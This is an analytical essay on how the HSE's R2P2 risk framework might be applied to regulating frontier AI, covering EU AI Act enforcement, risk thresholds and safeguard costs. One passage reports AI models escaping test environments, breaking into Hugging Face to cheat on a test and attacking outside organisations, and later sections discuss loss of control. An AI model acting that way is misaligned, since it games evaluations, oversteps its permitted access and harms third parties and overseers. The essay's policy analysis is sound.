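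A safeguard that nobody removes can itself do harm. A filter that blocks dangerous biology may also block a researcher working on a vaccine. An exemption for vetted users helps, but a small laboratory or a student may struggle to get one. People may also take precautions less seriously if some seem pointless, as many did with the ban on beef on the bone.

Companies may be slower to adopt precautions they expect to be permanent. Anthropic's policy allowed the decision to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 to be provisional, which is partly why the company could make it before it was certain the model needed ASL-3. A rule that treated every such decision as an admission of danger would encourage companies to wait for proof.

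A company is more likely to remove a safeguard too early when it gains from removing it. Filters cost money to run and annoy customers when they block harmless requests, and competitors may be selling a less restricted product. Even an honest company could favour the tests that support relaxing its safeguards, especially if it does not have to publish the others.

Ministers faced commercial pressure over beef as well. In February 1999, opposition MPs accused Brown of disappointing farmers after press hints that he would lift the ban. He replied that ignoring the chief medical officer would do the industry more harm by creating doubt about the safety of beef (Hansard, 1999). Brown could rely on advice from someone whose job did not depend on beef sales, a protection against commercial pressure that an AI company lacks when it assesses its own model.

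Competitive pressure would be easier to see if companies published their reason for relaxing each control. A company should say whether it has learned that the model is less dangerous than it thought, found another safeguard that works as well, or decided that the old safeguard puts it at too great a disadvantage against competitors. Outsiders could then check the evidence for the first two claims, and the government could decide whether the third reason was acceptable.

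A review date also needs a rule for what happens if the evidence is not ready. A company can end a safeguard that lapses automatically by delaying the research, but if the safeguard continues, those content with it have no reason to finish the work. For severe and irreversible harms, it would be safer to let the safeguard continue and require a public explanation, a new date and a named organisation responsible for completing the test.

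## Who would apply the HSE approach to AI and how costs would be weighed

R2P2 describes how a regulator with legal powers makes its judgements. A firm chooses its safety measures, but the HSE can reject them. Frontier AI developers still decide how much risk to accept, though the European Union increasingly supervises them. Neither of the British bodies closest to the problem can overrule the developers.

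### Who judges the risk today

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to address risks of large-scale harm. These risks include loss of control, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers can show compliance by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. The code is voluntary, so developers may comply in other ways.

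According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code lets developers choose what level of risk is acceptable. They must define it in advance, in measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and release a model only when every such risk is acceptable. This makes it harder for a company to relax its standard just before a launch, as Anthropic did with a security requirement in May 2025. But the company still sets the standard, whereas the HSE sets the upper limits for the firms it regulates.

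The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can demand documents, obtain access to a model for testing and require a developer to reduce a risk. It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

These powers make the AI Office the nearest equivalent to the HSE for frontier AI, but it has few people to use them. The unit responsible has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

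Its first major case concerns the summer's security tests. OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission questioned both companies in October. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 6 December, in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission was still assessing the replies.

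The AI Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asked whether the AI Act covers models that escape from tests. People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but Stanciuc notes that legal experts doubted this. Britain's 1974 Act covers research like other work, and the Science Museum case established that a possibility of danger is enough. But the 1974 Act protects only health and safety, so it would not cover an intrusion that only exposed data.

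In Britain, AISI has the technical expertise to test frontier models but no regulatory powers. It could publish the Zero Energy results, for example, but it could not have ordered OpenAI to delay a release because of them.

The HSE has powers but a narrower remit, regulating AI where it affects health and safety in the workplaces the HSE covers, and in machinery and other products for use at work. Employers must assess the health and safety risks from AI, including cyber security threats, and reduce them so far as is reasonably practicable. The HSE plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27, and wants to reach a point where AI risk is "no longer novel".

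The HSE could intervene if a chemical plant let an AI model control its valves unsafely, but it does not claim authority over a developer's decision to train or release the model. Section 3 of the 1974 Act might reach further, since it protects the public from risks that an employer's work creates. However, a court would have to accept that harm caused by a stranger using the model was a risk from the developer's own work.

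### Extending the 50-death limit

A regulator that took over this judgement would need to decide how much risk is too much. The only numerical limit for disasters in R2P2 is 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 or more people. One way to extend it is to require a tenth of the frequency for ten times the deaths:

maximum annual frequency = (1 ÷ 5,000) × (50 ÷ number of deaths)

The table compares this line with the stricter one, in which the frequency falls with the square of the number of deaths.

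| Deaths in one event | Limit if frequency falls in proportion | Limit if it falls with the square |
|---|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year | 1 in 2 million a year |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million a year | 1 in 2 trillion a year |

The proportional line has a precedent at chemical sites. R2P2 refers readers to techniques for extending the limit, and the HSE later gave inspectors instructions based on this line in its now-withdrawn *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. (COMAH is the set of regulations on major accident hazards.) The guidance placed the boundary of broadly acceptable risk 100 times lower than the line. Even so, the HSE's policy was to ask firms to adopt cheap or reasonably priced measures voluntarily, not to force a site to reduce a risk on these grounds alone.

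R2P2 would not support using the line for AI disasters that could kill a million people. The HSE intended the limit for major industrial installations, where an assessor can add up the accidents that might happen at one site. A frontier model may run in many countries at once, and the harm it causes depends on people and software that its developer does not control.

The choice of line also matters far more for larger disasters. The two limits in the table differ by a factor of 20 at 1,000 deaths and by a factor of 20,000 at a million deaths. R2P2 contains no guidance on which limit the regulator should use. The HSE describes its figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense, not as rigid benchmarks.

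The line also conflicts with R2P2 on the most extreme hazards. The line permits every outcome at some frequency, even human extinction, for which the limit would be about 1 in 800 billion a year. But the HSE believes that society regards some consequences as "too extreme, however small the likelihood", to accept any exposure to the hazard.

Even if everyone agreed on a limit for the risk, no developer could show that its model met it. After a given number of years without a disaster, a statistician can be 95% confident that the annual frequency is below about three divided by that number. Showing from experience alone that the frequency is below 1 in 100 million per year would take about 300 million years.

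Chemical companies can also estimate the risk of a disaster before one happens, by calculating it from the failure rates of individual parts. The HSE publishes failure rates for equipment at chemical sites, as well as rates for aircraft crashing into them. If a valve leaks once in 100 years and its alarm independently fails one time in 50, a leak without an alarm should happen about once in 5,000 years.

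Engineers can sometimes justify much smaller figures. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a US aviation standard under which failures that would prevent a safe landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Aircraft makers can test parts and study how they fail together. Nobody has comparable failure rates for an AI model's safeguards, partly because attackers keep looking for new ways around them.

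The risk from an error in the safety argument could also exceed the risk a developer calculates. Suppose the developer estimates that its model meets the limit of 1 in 100 million a year, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong and the true frequency is 1 in 10,000 a year. That possibility adds a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, ten times the limit.

### Proposals for AI risk thresholds

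Koessler and colleagues proposed a more modest use for such limits. A risk threshold limits how likely and how severe a harm may be, whereas a capability threshold is the level of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Capability thresholds are easier to test, but a developer that sets one without considering the likelihood of harm does not know how much risk it is accepting.

Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds. The developer or regulator decides how much risk is tolerable, works out how a model's abilities could lead to the harm, and finds the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit. That level becomes the capability threshold for everyday decisions.

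For example, suppose 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI. That means an average of 0.02 successful attempts a year. If society will allow AI to add no more than 0.01, the capability threshold is the point at which a model makes each group 1.5 times as likely to succeed. If the true number of groups is 200, the same model would add 0.1 successful attempts a year, ten times the limit.

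A developer can test how much its model helps people cause harm, but a government's intelligence agencies are better placed to estimate how many groups are trying to do so. Koessler and colleagues note this division of knowledge, which is a practical reason to involve a regulator.

Koessler and colleagues also thought that estimates of AI risk were too unreliable for a risk threshold to settle a decision by itself. Crossing a threshold could instead trigger more tests, or require the company to notify a regulator that could veto the release. A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce low estimates. Regulators could counter this by checking the figures, or companies could ask different assessors to estimate each step of an attack. The group concluded that regulators ultimately had the most legitimacy to set risk thresholds. One of its members, Markus Anderljung, later helped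 lead the drafting of the EU code's safety chapter, which leaves the acceptable level of risk to developers.

Researchers at Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI surveyed 166 experts in autumn 2024 for *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). Respondents generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They also wanted thresholds that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. They did not agree on how to justify particular thresholds, and they saw the lack of reliable ways to estimate risk as a major difficulty.

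The survey is better evidence about how to design thresholds than about whether to have them. Fewer than half of the 379 people invited took part, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have implied that thresholds were desirable. The scientific difficulty remains, since in 2026 Ziosi and colleagues still found no stable consensus on managing frontier AI risks.

A threshold would also be less strict than the ALARP test if a developer could stop improving safety once the risk was below the threshold. Koessler and colleagues note that many industries combine the two, with a fixed upper limit and an ALARP duty below it. This would suit AI better than a threshold alone, because a cheap filter may be worth adding even if nobody can tell whether a model's risk is above or below the limit.

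### Delay, rivals and unmeasured safeguards

The ALARP test also raises problems, because the costs and the possible harms are both very large. Suppose a developer would lose £1 billion by delaying a model for a month to improve its safeguards. With a disproportion factor of 10 and R2P2's 2001 value of £1 million for preventing a death, the delay would be justified if it prevented at least 100 expected deaths. For a disaster that would kill a million people, reducing the probability by 1 in 10,000 would be enough. No existing test could detect such a small change, so the result would depend on whose guess the regulator accepted.

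If the developer in the same example had sales of £20 billion a year, a fine of 3% would be £600 million, which is less than the cost of the delay. The AI Office's power to require safeguards may therefore be more useful than its power to fine.

Delay can lead to deaths as well as lost revenue. The HSE recognises that a dangerous technology can make people safer overall. Electricity, for instance, kills some people every year but saves many more by powering lighting, heating and life-support machines. An AI model might similarly help scientists develop a drug that saves 12,000 lives a year. If delaying the model by a month also delayed the drug by a month, about 1,000 more people would die. The delay would then have to reduce the chance of the million-death disaster by more than 1 in 1,000 to save lives on balance.

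R2P2 does not settle how to compare the benefits of a possible drug with the harm of a possible disaster when both estimates are speculative. A regulator could at least ask for the same kind of evidence for both. A developer that dismissed a disaster as hypothetical would need to show that the drug depended on the new model and that the drug's trials would not take years anyway.

A rival can also reduce the benefit of a safeguard. Suppose a filter would block 80% of the attacks attempted with one company's model, but half the blocked attackers switch to a rival's unprotected model. The filter would then prevent only 40% of the attacks, at the same cost to the company.

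R2P2 suggests that the government, not the firm, should consider this effect, as with rail passengers who switch to cars. A developer could therefore not excuse a missing safeguard by arguing that attackers could use a rival's model, but a government setting rules for the whole industry would have to consider where attackers would go.

A government has less control over rivals abroad. The HSE notes that what people tolerate "may differ in peace or war", which suggests that a country might accept a more dangerous model to avoid falling behind a hostile state. But R2P2 offers no way to distinguish a real emergency from commercial competition that a company describes as one. An international agreement would reduce the pressure to accept such models. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the EU renewed its efforts to negotiate one after the American midterm elections.

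The benefit of a safeguard can be uncertain even without a rival. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts thought that AI safeguards and DNA screening together could cut the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths from 1.5% to 0.4%. That would mean at least 1,100 fewer expected deaths a year. Using R2P2's value of £1 million for each death prevented, multiplied by a factor of 10, this would justify spending £11 billion a year.

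However, the experts were guessing, and their answers do not show how much of the reduction would come from AI safeguards. If a filter produced only 1% of the benefit, its cost limit would be £110 million a year. A developer could make the filter look like a bargain or a waste of money by choosing between these figures.

AI also has little established good practice that a regulator could use in place of this calculation. The HSE considers how widely people in the field accept a source of good practice, and a framework that a company writes for itself would be unlikely to pass that test. The EU code comes closer, because independent experts drafted it and it sets the same approach for every developer that follows it. But even widely accepted safeguards might not work.

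Better records would help, since near misses are more common than disasters. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. The European Commission has begun to ask for this kind of information. Uuk reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of incidents and the changes each company made afterwards. If every developer reported incidents in the same way, a regulator could eventually compare how often different safeguards fail.

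### Public concern and the bill to ban superintelligence

Public concern could justify strict controls before such records exist. Frontier AI has many of the features that R2P2 associates with societal concern. It could kill many people at once, most people find the danger hard to judge, and the people at risk are often not the ones who profit from it.

There are also signs of a political response. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in the US Congress to ban superintelligent AI (systems that far exceed human abilities). The bill had not become law by early December. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of concerns about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys that the Financial Times reported and Uuk summarised.

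The surveys are weak evidence about catastrophic risk. Someone may vote against a data centre because of its noise or its effect on electricity bills without fearing that AI will escape human control. To justify safety measures with surveys, a regulator would need ones that separated these concerns.

The bill addresses the danger more directly, but its two sponsors do not represent society as a whole. A vote in Congress would give a regulator much stronger evidence than the introduction of a bill that societal concern is strong enough to justify a ban. Neither would show a British regulator what people in Britain will tolerate.

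A company may listen to public concern and do more than the law requires, but R2P2 leaves the regulator to weigh that concern when setting the rules. This division makes sense because an epidemic or a failed water supply would harm people who never chose to use the company's model as well as the customers who did. A company that wants to release a model also has an interest in finding that the public is content.

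The case for leaving the decision to legislatures is even stronger for superintelligent AI than for nuclear power. The HSE left Parliament to decide whether the benefits of nuclear power justified its risks, even though engineers knew how to shut down a reactor. If superintelligent AI escaped control, people might be unable to reverse the decision to build it, and no regulator has a mandate to accept that risk on everyone's behalf. EU legislators have permitted advanced models subject to safety duties, but they have not separately decided whether anyone may build systems far beyond human ability.

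Legislatures are less suited to the technical questions. A law against superintelligent AI would have to define it, and a broad definition could prohibit useful systems that pose little danger. Lawmakers could decide whether to allow superintelligent AI and let a regulator judge when a model comes close to meeting the definition. Developers could still move to a country with no such law unless governments agreed on a common rule.

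### The case for a regulator and the case against

Supporters of applying the HSE approach to AI can point out that companies already decide how much risk the public must bear. Each time a company releases a frontier model, it accepts some chance of serious harm, usually without saying how large. If a regulator is not allowed to judge the risk because the evidence is poor, the decision stays with a company that has the same poor evidence and a financial interest in the answer. Under the HSE's approach, the company would have to justify its safeguards. The HSE also points out that the 1974 Act sets goals without prescribing methods, so it applies "regardless of the technology".

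The nuclear industry provides a precedent. The HSE published its limits even though experts doubted the figures, and an inquiry could then examine them in public.

Opponents can reply that the HSE's judgement depends on its experience. Its inspectors can draw on accepted good practice and decades of failure data, and can visit the sites they regulate. An AI regulator that followed the same procedure without this knowledge might call a model's risk tolerable with little idea how large it was. The public would probably trust that description more than a company's own claim, so a mistake could do more harm. If the result were permanent loss of control, the regulator might be unable to review its decision.

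This is a strong argument against letting a regulator certify frontier models as safe, but a much weaker one against giving it the power to refuse them. A regulator could block the release of an AI model whose developer had no reliable way to shut it down, just as the HSE could rule out a Chernobyl-type reactor on its design alone.

The regulator would still need enough independent knowledge to recognise such a flaw. In an open letter to EU leaders, campaigners and researchers warned that the most demanding duties under the AI Act depend on what developers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they asked the EU to build the capacity to check those claims, including companies' computing power use and test results. Without that capacity, a small office could lack the evidence it needs to use its legal power to refuse a dangerous model.
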